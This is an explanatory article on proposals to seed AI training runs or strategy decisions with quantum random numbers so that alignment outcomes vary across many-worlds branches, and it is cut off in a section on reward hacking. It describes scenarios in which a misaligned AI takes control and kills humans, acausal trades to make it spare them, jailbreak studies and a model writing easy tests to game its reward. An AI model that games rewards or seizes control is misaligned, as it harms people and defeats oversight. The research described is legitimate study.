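# Using quantum random numbers in AI development decisions to make outcomes differ across branches

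## Branches, branch weight and two kinds of uncertainty

Quantum randomization of AI development is a proposal that AI developers use quantum measurements to make some of their choices. These can be small, such as the choice of a training seed, the number that determines the pseudorandom parts of a training run (for example, a neural network's starting parameters and the order of its training data), or large, such as the choice of a laboratory's research strategy. The idea depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in a separate history. People in different histories would then try different things, and some might end up with AI that acts on human values even if others fail. The literature is small and consists mostly of forum posts and comments.

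### The many-worlds interpretation

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wavefunction, which can be a combination, or superposition, of several alternatives. Between measurements the wavefunction changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. Yet anyone who measures the system finds a single result. To account for this, textbooks add a second rule that the wavefunction "collapses" at random to one of the alternatives when the system is measured.

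In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the second rule. Blackshaw and Franklin explain in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) that he treated measuring instruments and observers as physical systems that obey the same equation as any other. After a measurement, the superposition contains several versions of the observer, each of whom has seen a different result.

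Take a quantum coin. A device fires a single photon at a half-silvered mirror and displays "heads" if the photon passes through and "tails" if it bounces off. After the toss the whole system is in the state

α |heads⟩ + β |tails⟩

where |heads⟩ stands for everything as it is when the display reads heads, including the person looking at it, and |tails⟩ stands for the same things when it reads tails. Physicists call the numbers α and β amplitudes. With a collapse rule, one of the two terms vanishes. Without it both remain, but they very soon stop affecting each other, because light, air molecules and whatever else touches the display carry the difference outward. This process is decoherence. Each term then develops as if the other did not exist, and such a term, a history with definite objects and people in it, is a branch. A branch has one past and many futures. Nobody in one branch can observe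 another or send a message to it.

A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, |α|² for heads and |β|² for tails, and the weights of all branches add up to 1. A fair quantum coin gives each result a weight of 1/2. A mirror that lets less light through might give heads 1/3 and tails 2/3. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives these same numbers as the probabilities of the two results. Splitting doesn't add to the total weight. Ten tosses of a fair quantum coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and the branches with any given sequence have a total weight of 1/1,024.

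The odds of an outcome depend on the total weight of its branches, not on how many there are. The coin with weights of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails seems to produce one branch of each, but laboratory statistics contradict the even odds that counting would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) shows how weight and counting can agree. If the people who saw tails toss a second, fair quantum coin whose result nobody cares about, there are three branches of equal weight, and two of them contain tails. In practice nobody can count branches anyway, because there is no sharp definition of when one branch becomes two.

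Probability is still an awkward notion in a theory where everything possible happens. One answer in the encyclopedia uses a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and an assistant carries them to room A or room B depending on a quantum result. Each version of the experimenter wakes in one room and, with eyes still shut, does not know which. This is ordinary ignorance, which a probability can express. The account needs a further assumption that the probability should equal the branch weight, and philosophers have tried for decades to derive this from something more basic. Blackshaw and Franklin call the whole matter "strongly contested".

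Physicists also disagree about whether the many-worlds interpretation is correct. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 responses, as Scientific American reported in *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025). Of the respondents, 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that many physicists learn as students, and 15% favored many-worlds. Another 7% favored Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, and about 4% favored theories in which the wavefunction occasionally collapses by itself. Only 24% of respondents thought their favored interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or useful.

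Experiments have not settled the question, because the rival theories mostly predict the same results. Theories of spontaneous collapse are an exception. They predict tiny violations of energy conservation, and physicists have ruled out some versions by looking for these violations and not finding them. Distinguishing many-worlds from an ideal collapse at measurement would require completely undoing a measurement, including the changes in the device that recorded it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is far beyond foreseeable technology. So a developer who draws a quantum random number and sees one result will have no way to check whether other versions of the developer saw different ones.

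### Quantum and pseudorandom numbers

Most "random" numbers in computing come from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a seed into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The formula is deterministic, so the seed 42 gives the same sequence every time and in every branch. The only exceptions are hardware faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Engineers design against such errors, and the branches in which one spoils a given calculation have very little weight. If a laboratory settles on seed 42 and the world then splits a trillion times, nearly all the resulting laboratories still train with the same pseudorandom choices.

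A quantum random number generator (QRNG) works like a quantum coin tossed many times. Its output comes from a quantum measurement, so each possible output occurs in some branch. A QRNG that delivers 32 fair bits has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible outputs, and the branches that receive any particular one have a total weight of 1 in 2³². Developers who want their training runs to differ between branches can keep their pseudorandom generator and seed it with a single quantum number. Different seeds then produce different pseudorandom numbers throughout training.

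Nobody can tell from a number alone which kind of generator produced it. Many programs take their seeds from sources somewhere in between, such as the computer's clock. Whether those seeds already differ from branch to branch depends on how fast microscopic quantum noise grows large enough to change a clock reading.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A fair quantum coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. It will land heads in branches with half the weight and tails in branches with the other half, and uncertainty about the result is called quantum uncertainty. A sensible person would also give a 1/2 chance that the digit of pi 10⁴⁰ places after the decimal point is odd, since nobody has calculated it. But that digit is the same in every branch, because mathematics does not vary between them. Uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty.

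Suppose a town's survival depends on one of these bets. If it depends on the coin, the town is certain to survive in half of the branches by weight. If it depends on the digit, the town survives in every branch or in none, with a 50% chance of each. The expected total weight of the branches in which it survives is one half in both cases, but only the bet on the digit carries a risk that it survives in none.

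A QRNG can sometimes turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. If it chooses which of several billion distant digits of pi to look up, each digit is still a fixed mathematical fact, but people in different branches look up different digits, and about half of them by weight should find an odd one. The method fails if the answer does not depend on the draw. For example, every decimal digit of one third is 3, so people in every branch find the same digit. An AI developer who draws a seed or a strategy from a QRNG does not know beforehand which case applies. The options may differ in whether they lead to an aligned AI, as the digits of pi do, or they may all lead to the same result.

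### What a 20% chance of success means

Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment, the problem of building AI that acts on human values, need not believe that humanity solves it in 20% of branches. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, made this point in a comment that David Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Soares guessed that "whether we win or lose from the current board position is grossly overdetermined". If so, nearly all branches from here end the same way, and the 20% measures human ignorance of which way that is.

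A little notation keeps the two quantities apart. Call a branch aligned if humanity ends up in it with AI that acts on human values. Let the success weight, W, be the total weight of aligned branches among those that descend from a given moment, as a share of all the weight that descends from it. A person who follows the Born rule and is unsure what W is should set the probability of success, p, equal to the average of W over all the values it might have:

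p = E[W]

Very different beliefs about W can lead to p = 0.2. One person may be sure that W is 0.2 because they think the outcome depends entirely on future quantum events. Another may think that W is close to 1 if current alignment methods are sound and close to 0 if they are not, and give a 20% probability that they are sound. A third may give a 20% chance that W is 0.7 and an 80% chance that it is 0.075, which averages to 0.2. All three would report "20%", but the second believes that there are probably almost no aligned branches.

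There are good reasons to expect that much of the uncertainty is logical. Whether a training method can give a very capable AI the intended goals is largely a fact about how learning works, which is the same in every branch. Branches also share whatever happened before they split. A program that already contains a bug when it starts to run returns the same wrong answer in nearly every branch that descends from that moment, even though the programmer might have avoided the mistake in a branch that split off a year earlier. But AI development also depends on who meets whom, who has which idea first and how close votes turn out, and quantum noise may well affect such events over years. Soares's "grossly overdetermined" is a guess about how these considerations balance, and nobody has measured W.

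### From a random number to a payment

The size of W matters even to people in branches where alignment fails, because of a possible trade. If a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human ones, takes control in some branch, it can gain a planet's worth of material by killing the humans there. People in an aligned branch could resolve to make a cross-branch payment, spending some of their own resources on that AI's goals if it spares the humans. No message can pass between the branches, so each side has to reason about what the other would do. Decision theorists call this acausal trade. In Matolcsi's version, a civilization that has solved alignment simulates many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, and gives ten real planets to each simulated AI that takes over and leaves the humans alone. An AI that has taken over in reality cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations,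 so it has a reason to spare the humans. The strength of that reason depends on W. When a reader raised the idea in a comment on Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares doubted that the trade would be worthwhile. In another comment, which Matolcsi also quotes, Soares supposed that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. Aligned branches would then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, about one part in 4 × 10²², and by Soares's estimate the survivors could hardly buy a single star for everyone else with all the matter they had.

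Matolcsi replies that the odds are much better than that, and that W need not be measured from the present. People in branches that split off 200 years ago could run the same simulations, so their successes count too. This reply strengthens the case for payment but weakens the case for deliberate randomization, because a quantum draw today can affect only the branches that descend from today. If older branches already contain enough successes to pay for everyone, the draw adds little.

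A draw among equally promising options also leaves the average of W where it was. It can only make W less likely to fall close to zero, and for that to save anyone through a cross-branch payment, all of the following have to hold:

1. The many-worlds interpretation is true, or some other theory on which every result of a quantum measurement occurs.
2. Developers take the number from a quantum measurement and act on whatever it turns out to be.
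3. The number makes a lasting difference, so that AIs from different seeds or different strategies differ in whether they are aligned.
4. At least one of the options in the draw leads to alignment. If no available method can work, people in every branch fail, each in their own way.
5. Without the draw, the branches would mostly have gone the same way. If ordinary quantum noise already makes them differ enough, the draw is superfluous.
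6. The aligned branches that result have enough weight to fund a worthwhile offer, the people in them choose to make it, and a misaligned AI elsewhere foresees the offer and spares the humans in its own branch.

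## What has been proposed

Most of the proposals come from two internet forums, LessWrong, where people discuss rationality and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and work. All the writers want branches to differ more than they otherwise would, but they propose randomizing different things, from a single operation inside a neural network to the course of the whole AI field. Some would be satisfied if humanity survived in some branch, while others hope that the survivors will help everyone else.

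### Randomizing everything or only large decisions

Nuño Sempere's *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), published on the blog Measure is unceasing and on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers extinction from any cause, including AI, asteroids and pandemics. Sempere argues that a quantum draw is useful only if it affects whether the catastrophe happens. Choosing a house's color with a quantum coin creates branches with differently colored houses, but an asteroid already on its way to Earth will arrive in all of them. Sempere's goal is decorrelation, which means making success or failure in one branch less tied to success or failure in another. The branches don't need to be fully independent, because even partial decorrelation gives some protection. Sempere expects decorrelation to raise the chance that at least one branch survives, but not to improve any individual's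 odds of survival.

One way to make outcomes differ across branches is to add quantum randomness everywhere and hope that some of it matters. Random.org, a website that gives random numbers to the public, could take them from quantum measurements, so that its users would act differently in different branches. Developers could also connect a quantum random number generator to cryptocurrency contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money automatically, and other people might then build quantum lotteries on top. Sempere guessed that such projects would need less than 10 million, presumably dollars, in initial funding, and that backers of the cryptocurrency version might earn their money back. This approach doesn't require knowing where the danger lies, so it might also protect against man-made risks that nobody has thought of.

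But Sempere also doubts that small events grow into large differences in extinction risk on their own. If that is right, most of the new randomness does little to make extinction risk differ across branches. For example, a raffle drawn with random.org will have different winners in different branches, but AI laboratories will probably still train the same models in all of them.

The alternative is to target a few large decisions. When a catastrophe seems near and several incompatible responses seem about equally promising, a quantum draw could choose between them. Sempere's main example is a decision by Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, on whether to invest in OpenAI or to double an earlier investment. Nobody knows how big a decision must be to make survival in different branches less correlated, but Sempere leans toward thinking it must be very big. Shutting down OpenAI might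 be enough, but Sempere does not think anyone could achieve that.

Requiring that the options look equally good limits how much randomizing lowers the average chance of success. If a funder gives one plan a 30% chance of success and another 28%, choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the average to 29%. If the second plan has only a 10% chance, the average falls to 20%. Sempere names this as a drawback of the whole idea, because people often know which option is best, and adding randomness then makes outcomes worse on average. Indiscriminate randomness has the same problem wherever it replaces a decision that someone would have made well.

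Donations suit this approach because many donors can't tell which charity is best. In a donor lottery, several people pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Sempere suggested using a quantum draw for large donor lotteries. In *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines*, a LessWrong user called Kuira described a version for a single donor, who gives the full sum to a different alignment organization in different branches. If the donor has a million dollars and uses two quantum coin tosses to choose among four organizations, each organization gets the whole million in a quarter of the branches by weight, instead of $250,000 in all of them. This could matter if a project needs a million dollars to start. If $250,000 helps each organization a quarter as much as a million would, the draw changes the spread of results but not the average.

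For the plan to work, the donor must also follow the result of the draw. In a reply to Kuira, another user pointed out that people may abandon the plan if they dislike the result. A donor who draws again until their favorite organization comes up will give to that organization in every branch.

Sempere was later "no longer as excited" and added a note to the post saying so, which quoted two comments to explain why. One says there are so many branches that a deliberate split is extremely unlikely to make the difference between some survivors and none. The other says that branches diverge naturally. Molecular noise affects how DNA recombines when sperm and egg cells form, so people with different genes are born in different branches, and their societies should drift apart within hundreds of years at most. The first comment is a serious problem for anyone whose only goal is for at least one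 branch to survive. It matters less for the hope of a cross-branch payment, because a few freak survivors could not fund one anyway. The natural divergence in the second comment may be too slow to separate branches that split today before they build very powerful AI.

### Quantum numbers inside neural networks

In 2023 a new LessWrong user, goedelpilled, proposed randomizing the AI systems themselves. *Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* recommends that developers take seeds for large AI systems from a QRNG during training, everyday use, or both. The user hoped that humanity would then survive misaligned AI in at least some futures, and argued that the measure costs so little that it is worth taking even for someone who thinks many-worlds is unlikely.

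The first step would be to change dropout, a technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. A program would request a number from an online quantum random number generator, scramble it with a hash function, and use the result to seed the dropout function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Developers have trained several large language models without dropout, although the author believed that all such models use it. A quantum seed could instead determine the initial weights or the order of the training data. Later versions might use quantum seeds when a finished model produces answers, and might get them from a device built into the computer or its chips.

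The online services the author found charged about $0.005 per request. At that price, a single number for a whole training run would cost half a cent, and one number for each of 100 dropout layers would cost 50 cents. Fetching a new number for every layer at each of a million training steps would cost $500,000, but one quantum seed is enough for the entire run. A company that made a separate request for each of a billion chatbot answers a day would pay $5 million a day. The author expected prices to fall as demand grew.

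*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes a plug-in quantum device, designed for security, that supplies a language model with 600 million random bits per second, enough for almost 19 million 32-bit seeds. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, with the help of a pseudorandom number, so an attacker who can manipulate the generator can make the model pick a particular one. In the experiments, this attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against an ordinary pseudorandom generator, but only about as often as chance against the quantum device. If many-worlds is true, a model with such a device also gives different answers in different branches as a side effect.

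Some readers asked whether developers who adopted quantum seeds might fall behind their competitors. This seems unlikely for training because, as one commenter noted, language models already use random seeds at several points, so a developer only has to change where a number comes from. It is much less certain that a different seed would change a model's goals, and the author recognized that the proposal fails if it does not. AI systems that vary a lot would also be harder to trust, so the author proposed designing the hash so that nearly all quantum numbers lead to the same behavior and a small fraction lead to something very different.

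The reserve probability, q, is the chance that a quantum lottery selects a strategy other than the preferred one, and therefore the combined weight of the branches where this happens. A small q protects reliability in most branches but limits what the lottery can accomplish. If q is 0.001 and the preferred strategy leads to misaligned AI, the lottery can add at most 0.001 to the combined weight of successful branches, even if every alternative strategy works.

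### Should it be done quietly?

*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* identifies complacency as the main concern. People who believe in many-worlds might put less effort into other safety work if they thought some branches were already safe, and if many-worlds is false, the quantum seeds would not make up for the lost effort. The paper therefore suggests building quantum seeds into the low-level functions of machine-learning libraries, where few people would notice them.

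The worry is reasonable, but secrecy is a poor way to deal with it. Thousands of developers can read PyTorch's code, and many would notice a function that contacts an outside server for random numbers. They would have good reason to object, because researchers often repeat a training run with the same seed to find a bug or check a result, and they could not do so if a library secretly replaced the seed. An open system could record the quantum number so that researchers could repeat the run. The attack on language models' pseudorandom generators also shows that a source of random numbers can be a security weakness, so the people who run an AI system need to know where its numbers come from. If they found out that safety advocates had secretly changed the source, they might be less willing to accept other safety measures from them.

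Explaining the proposal properly would address much of the complacency. A draw between equally promising seeds doesn't improve anyone's own odds, so someone who wants as many branches as possible to go well has as much reason to work on alignment as before. Someone who cares mainly about having at least one aligned branch might rationally do a little less. Secrecy would prevent that only while it lasted, which might not be long, since the suggestion appeared on a public forum.

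### A lottery for the whole field

A LessWrong post from May 2025 proposes randomizing the strategy of the whole AI field. A published procedure would generate a random number on a prearranged date. If the number came out above the 95th percentile, everyone would adopt the very pessimistic strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and follow the advice of Nate Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, with less argument and more urgency. For example, employees of a laboratory would resign if Soares and Yudkowsky said it was doing more harm than good. People who found this too drastic could use the 99th percentile instead. The post offers the idea tentatively and asks readers whether it makes sense.

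In this lottery, q is 0.05, or 0.01 for the more reluctant participants. Sempere's targeted draws lose little because the options look about equally good. This lottery instead allows an option that most people in the field reject, and limits the expected loss by making that option rare. The lottery also depends on everyone using the same random number. If five laboratories each made a separate draw with a 5% chance of stopping, all five would stop in only about one part in 3 million of the total branch weight. With a shared number, they would all stop in 5% of it. The different thresholds are compatible because any number high enough for the reluctant participants to stop is also high enough for everyone else.

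The number would have to come from a quantum random number generator (QRNG), and participants would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. Getting companies to obey the result would be harder. A company that draws a high number would have to give up its business, knowing that its counterparts in most other branches carry on. A single donor can quietly ignore a draw, and a company under pressure from investors and rivals has much stronger reasons to do so. If companies ignore unwelcome results, nearly all branches will stay on the same course.

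### Surviving somewhere or rescuing the rest

In the May 2025 post, the purpose of having survivors is to rescue others. The post builds on the discussion of David Matolcsi's proposal to pay AIs that spare humans, and it covers distant planets as well as branches. In its scenario, a misaligned AI takes over one planet and scans its inhabitants' brains before killing them. Millions of years later, as its machines spread through space, they may meet people from a planet where alignment succeeded. The AI could sell them the scans, and they could bring the dead back as simulations. The author estimated that computers near the limits of efficiency could run 8 billion simulated people on 16,000 watts, about as much power as an electric car uses. This would require a simulated brain to use about 10 million times less energy than a living one. If only 0.1% of planets survived and each ran 1,000 copies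 of humanity, there would be as many people as if no planet had failed.

One commenter doubted that a stored brain would be worth much. The scans could also be sold only between planets, not between branches. Survivors in another branch could still simulate people who resemble the dead, or offer an AI a cross-branch trade to spare the living.

Another LessWrong post, *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, relies on physical travel between branches. It imagines ten identical universes, in each of which a trolley is about to run over the same person. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping all ten trolleys and otherwise does nothing. Button B uses a QRNG and is certain to stop exactly one. Either button saves one life on average. But the person is also an expert surgeon. If travel between universes is possible, the survivor of button B can visit the other nine and revive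 their counterparts, and if p is the probability that such travel is possible, the expected number of lives saved is

1 + 9p

Button B is therefore better unless the added burden of using a QRNG is worse than losing 9p lives. If p, the chance of travel, is 1%, that limit is 0.09 of a life. The calculation includes no benefit from travel for button A because, when A fails, nobody is left to travel.

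Ordinary quantum mechanics gives no reason to expect such travel. The post takes the possibility from the physicist David Deutsch, who has argued that a time traveler would arrive in a parallel universe, and adds that a future theory of physics might or might not permit the journey. A commenter suggested that acausal trade might allow survivors to bring back the dead even without travel. The formula also works for a cross-branch payment, with p as the chance that the payment persuades the AIs in the other nine universes to spare people. The post also discusses the danger that greater variety could create a universe worse than any that would otherwise have existed.

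These aims require very different amounts of success. If only one of the 2³² possible 32-bit seeds leads to aligned AI, that is enough for someone who wants humanity to survive somewhere. Trading with a misaligned AI in another branch is much harder. If that AI values resources in other branches in proportion to their weight, an aligned branch must offer it more than (1 − W)/W planets for each planet the AI gives up, where W is the total weight of the aligned branches. With a single lucky seed, this threshold is about 4.3 billion planets. If the public lottery worked in exactly the 5% of branches that drew a high number, the threshold would be 19 planets.

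Kuira's view lies between these two, in that a second good future is worth having but adds less than the first. One LessWrong reader defended quantum seeds on similar grounds, treating the first good worlds as especially valuable and counting further ones for less until they make up perhaps half the total weight. *Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* was updated with an objection from a critic on Reddit, who rejected the whole approach. The critic argued that the goal should be to avoid catastrophe in as many universes as possible, and that anyone who wants only one good universe need do nothing, since whatever physics allows already happens somewhere.

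### Use in practice

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers, is the only organization reported to have made a decision of this kind with quantum random numbers. According to Sempere, it admitted some of its students by a quantum draw, probably in 2019. Sempere also relayed reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, or the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, or both, had a similar idea earlier. An admissions draw does little harm if the organizers cannot tell which of the last few applicants is best. Its effect on AI would be slow and indirect, since a student would first have to enter the field and then influence it.

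Some people have applied the idea to their own lives. One LessWrong commenter reported making all sorts of everyday decisions with an app that fetched quantum random numbers from the internet. As of December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have adopted any of these proposals for its training seeds or its strategy.

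## Quantum seeds in a training run

Adding a quantum random number to a training run is easy and cheap, but it is much harder to establish whether the number changes the finished AI's goals. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### From a measurement to a seed

A QRNG can measure photons one at a time, but many fast devices measure the faint fluctuations of the electromagnetic field that remain in complete darkness. The generator in *Ultra-fast real-time quantum random number generator with correlated measurement outcomes* (2018) uses a laser and a half-silvered mirror that sends half of the beam to each of two light detectors. Fluctuations that enter from the mirror's unlit side make one detector produce slightly more current than the other. The difference between the currents is random and follows a bell curve.

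Electronics then turn the difference into a whole number. By this point ordinary electronic noise has mixed with the quantum noise, as in the chip that *Integrated Differential Conjugate Homodyne Detection for Quantum Random Number Generation* (2024) describes. Cryptographers worry that an attacker who controls the electronic noise could predict part of the output, and *Maximization of Extractable Randomness in a Quantum Random-Number Generator* (2014) offers a way to extract numbers that do not depend on that noise. A quantum seed needs the same protection because, if the electronic noise is the same in two branches, any bits that come from it alone will be the same too.

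Engineers therefore estimate how much randomness the quantum part contributes. The usual measure is min-entropy,

H = −log₂ m

where m is the probability of the likeliest reading for someone who already knows the electronic noise. If m is 1/1,024, each reading contains 10 usable bits, even if the electronics print more digits. A hash function then compresses the readings to the usable length. In Toeplitz hashing, a common choice, each output bit records whether a certain selection of the raw bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Changing any one bit in the selection flips the result, so an output bit can differ between branches even if most of the raw bits behind it do not.

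In a reply to *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines*, a LessWrong user guessed that only about 1 in 10,000 bits from a free QRNG is truly quantum and that the rest is thermal noise, and Kuira asked for a source. Published designs do far better. The device in *Enhancing quantum entropy in vacuum-based quantum random number generator* (2018) kept 85.3% of its raw bits after hashing, and 63% when the researchers turned down the laser. Even if the guess were right, it would hardly matter for a seed, because a batch of 320,000 raw bits would contain about 32 quantum ones, and hashing could combine the batch into one 32-bit seed.

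One quantum bit is enough to divide the branches between two seeds. If it sets the last binary digit of the seed, developers might train with seed 42 in half of the branches by weight and seed 43 in the other half. A good pseudorandom generator turns neighboring seeds into unrelated sequences, so the two training runs differ from their first random choice onward. Additional quantum bits increase the number of different runs but don't make any two runs differ more.

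### Where the seed enters training

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers shape its behavior with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones.

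Pre-training starts from random weights, and later stages start from the weights the previous stage produced. Some fine-tuning methods also add a small set of new weights, part of which starts out random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the fine-tuning seed determined the random starting values of these added weights and the order of the training data. Shuffling the data is standard in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

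Dropout is much less common. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that large models no longer use it, and the 2023 report on Meta's LLaMA models doesn't mention it. In 2023 goedelpilled believed that all large language models used dropout, which was true of an older generation. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which Google and OpenAI released between 2018 and 2020, all used a dropout rate of 10%. Dropout prevents a network from memorizing its training data, which is a small risk when the model sees each text only once. Liu and colleagues pre-trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it did better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions.

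More recently, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also switched dropout off, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) set it to zero by default and tried higher rates only as an experiment. At a rate of zero, PyTorch's dropout function removes nothing, whatever the seed. The first step in goedelpilled's plan, a quantum seed for dropout, would therefore have no effect on many current pre-training runs. It could still affect fine-tuning that goes through the same data several times, where Liu and colleagues turned dropout on.

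Reinforcement learning uses random numbers throughout. A model typically writes several answers to each prompt, and a random number helps to pick every word. A different seed leads to different answers, which earn different rewards and change the weights differently. The seed can also affect the simulated environment in which an AI agent trains. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes agents that practice in environments such as an online shop, where one seed controls several of the random number generators. All the main experiments used seed 0.

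A developer who replaces such a fixed seed with a quantum number still has to check which random choices the number controls. In *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), the main seed was 42, and it determined the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers during reinforcement learning. But in one stage of supervised training, the program that shuffled the data had its own seed, 0, so replacing 42 with a quantum number would not have changed the order of that data. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed affected the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so runs with three different seeds used the same examples in the same order.

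### A hash that leaves most seeds harmless

To change the model's behavior for only a few quantum numbers, goedelpilled's plan needs a function that gives most numbers the same output. An ordinary hash function would be unsuitable because it spreads its outputs as evenly as possible.

A simple gate could draw 32 quantum random bits and check the first ten. If any of them is a one, the program trains with seed 42, and people in those branches get the model they would have had anyway. If all ten are zeros, the program uses the other 22 bits as the seed. The branches where this happens have a combined weight of 1/1,024, which is the reserve probability, q, and they divide among about 4 million seeds.

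This gate controls how often the seed changes, but not how much the change matters. If training produces much the same AI with every seed, the rare branches get much the same AI too. Developers could let the gate switch something larger, such as the training method, but then they would be randomizing their strategy rather than just a seed.

The gate also has to act rarely. Acting only once per training run confines the unusual model to the rare branches. If the gate acted each time a finished model answered a question, a service that gives a billion answers a day would give almost a million unusual ones in every branch. Users would lose the reliability that the hash should protect, and the branches would hardly differ in how often the model misbehaves.

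### Different weights, similar scores

A different seed certainly leads to different weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change is enough. They trained an image-recognition network for a while, made two copies, altered one slightly, and then trained both with the same data order and other random choices. At the very start of training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. After 0.5% of the training time, the same alterations had much less effect, and after half of it, only very large ones mattered.

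The researchers tested whether the solutions differed by blending the weights of the two trained networks in various proportions. If both copies had settled on nearly the same solution, the blends should have worked about as well as the originals, but they did much worse. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the researchers also tried rearranging the neurons to match. This didn't help, which suggests that the networks had learned somewhat different functions.

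Pre-trained networks were usually much more stable, although longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable for some language models. A quantum number should therefore change the weights most reliably if it is used at the start of pre-training.

Models with very different weights can still perform equally well. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Models of the same size got similar test scores. Only two runs stood out as failures, both of the largest size and both with a sudden jump in training error. However, models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is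 the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Average scores also vary little between seeds in some larger models. A 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) scored between 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds. Scores can vary more with fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

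Larger models may depend less on their seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much the seed affects next-word predictions in the PolyPythias models. Early in training, all the models learned how common each word is, and their predictions became alike. The predictions then diverged as the models learned to use context, and later slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in the larger models and hardly happened in the smallest. Predictions of rare words remained more sensitive to the seed than predictions of common ones.

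A seed can determine whether a model acquires a particular ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 and gave each copy different random weights in its final layers. They trained each copy on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to answer in the required format, and when they made up more than 20%, all 80 learned to do so. At 10%, the copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least as well as guessing.

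The split depended on the model's size as well as its data. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run when questions made up 10% of the mixture, but showed a similar split when the share was lower. The seed affected the result when training made success possible but not certain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects such sudden gains to the point when a model learns which earlier words to look at for a given task.

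### Seeds and misaligned behavior

Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, so researchers infer them from behavior. One useful test is whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make it comply with requests it should refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with a billion parameters each, one for each combination of 25 pre-training datasets, three pre-training seeds and two safety-training seeds. They tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

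The pre-training seed had a large effect on which jailbreaks worked. Two models that shared a pre-training run and differed only in the seed for safety training failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pre-training seeds differed but the data was the same, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. When two models had different pre-training seeds, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of comparisons. Developers who drew one of the rare seeds in goedelpilled's scheme would therefore have to repeat their safety tests.

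Sharing initial weights or data order between two runs had no measurable effect on how much the resulting models differed, which suggests that a quantum number needs to set only one of the two. But reruns with the same seed also produced noticeably different models because of tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, so a new seed may add little to the existing noise.

Jailbreak success rates depended more on the data. Chang and colleagues estimate that the dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pre-training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. A model's success rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by about 3.4 percentage points. All the models tended to fail against the strongest attacks. A lucky seed gave a somewhat safer model with different weak points, a much smaller change than turning a misaligned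 AI into an aligned one.

We may learn more about goals from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task, for example by writing an easy test for its own faulty program. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters worked on programming problems that had such loopholes. The researchers noted the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first step at which hacks made up at least half of a model's attempts.

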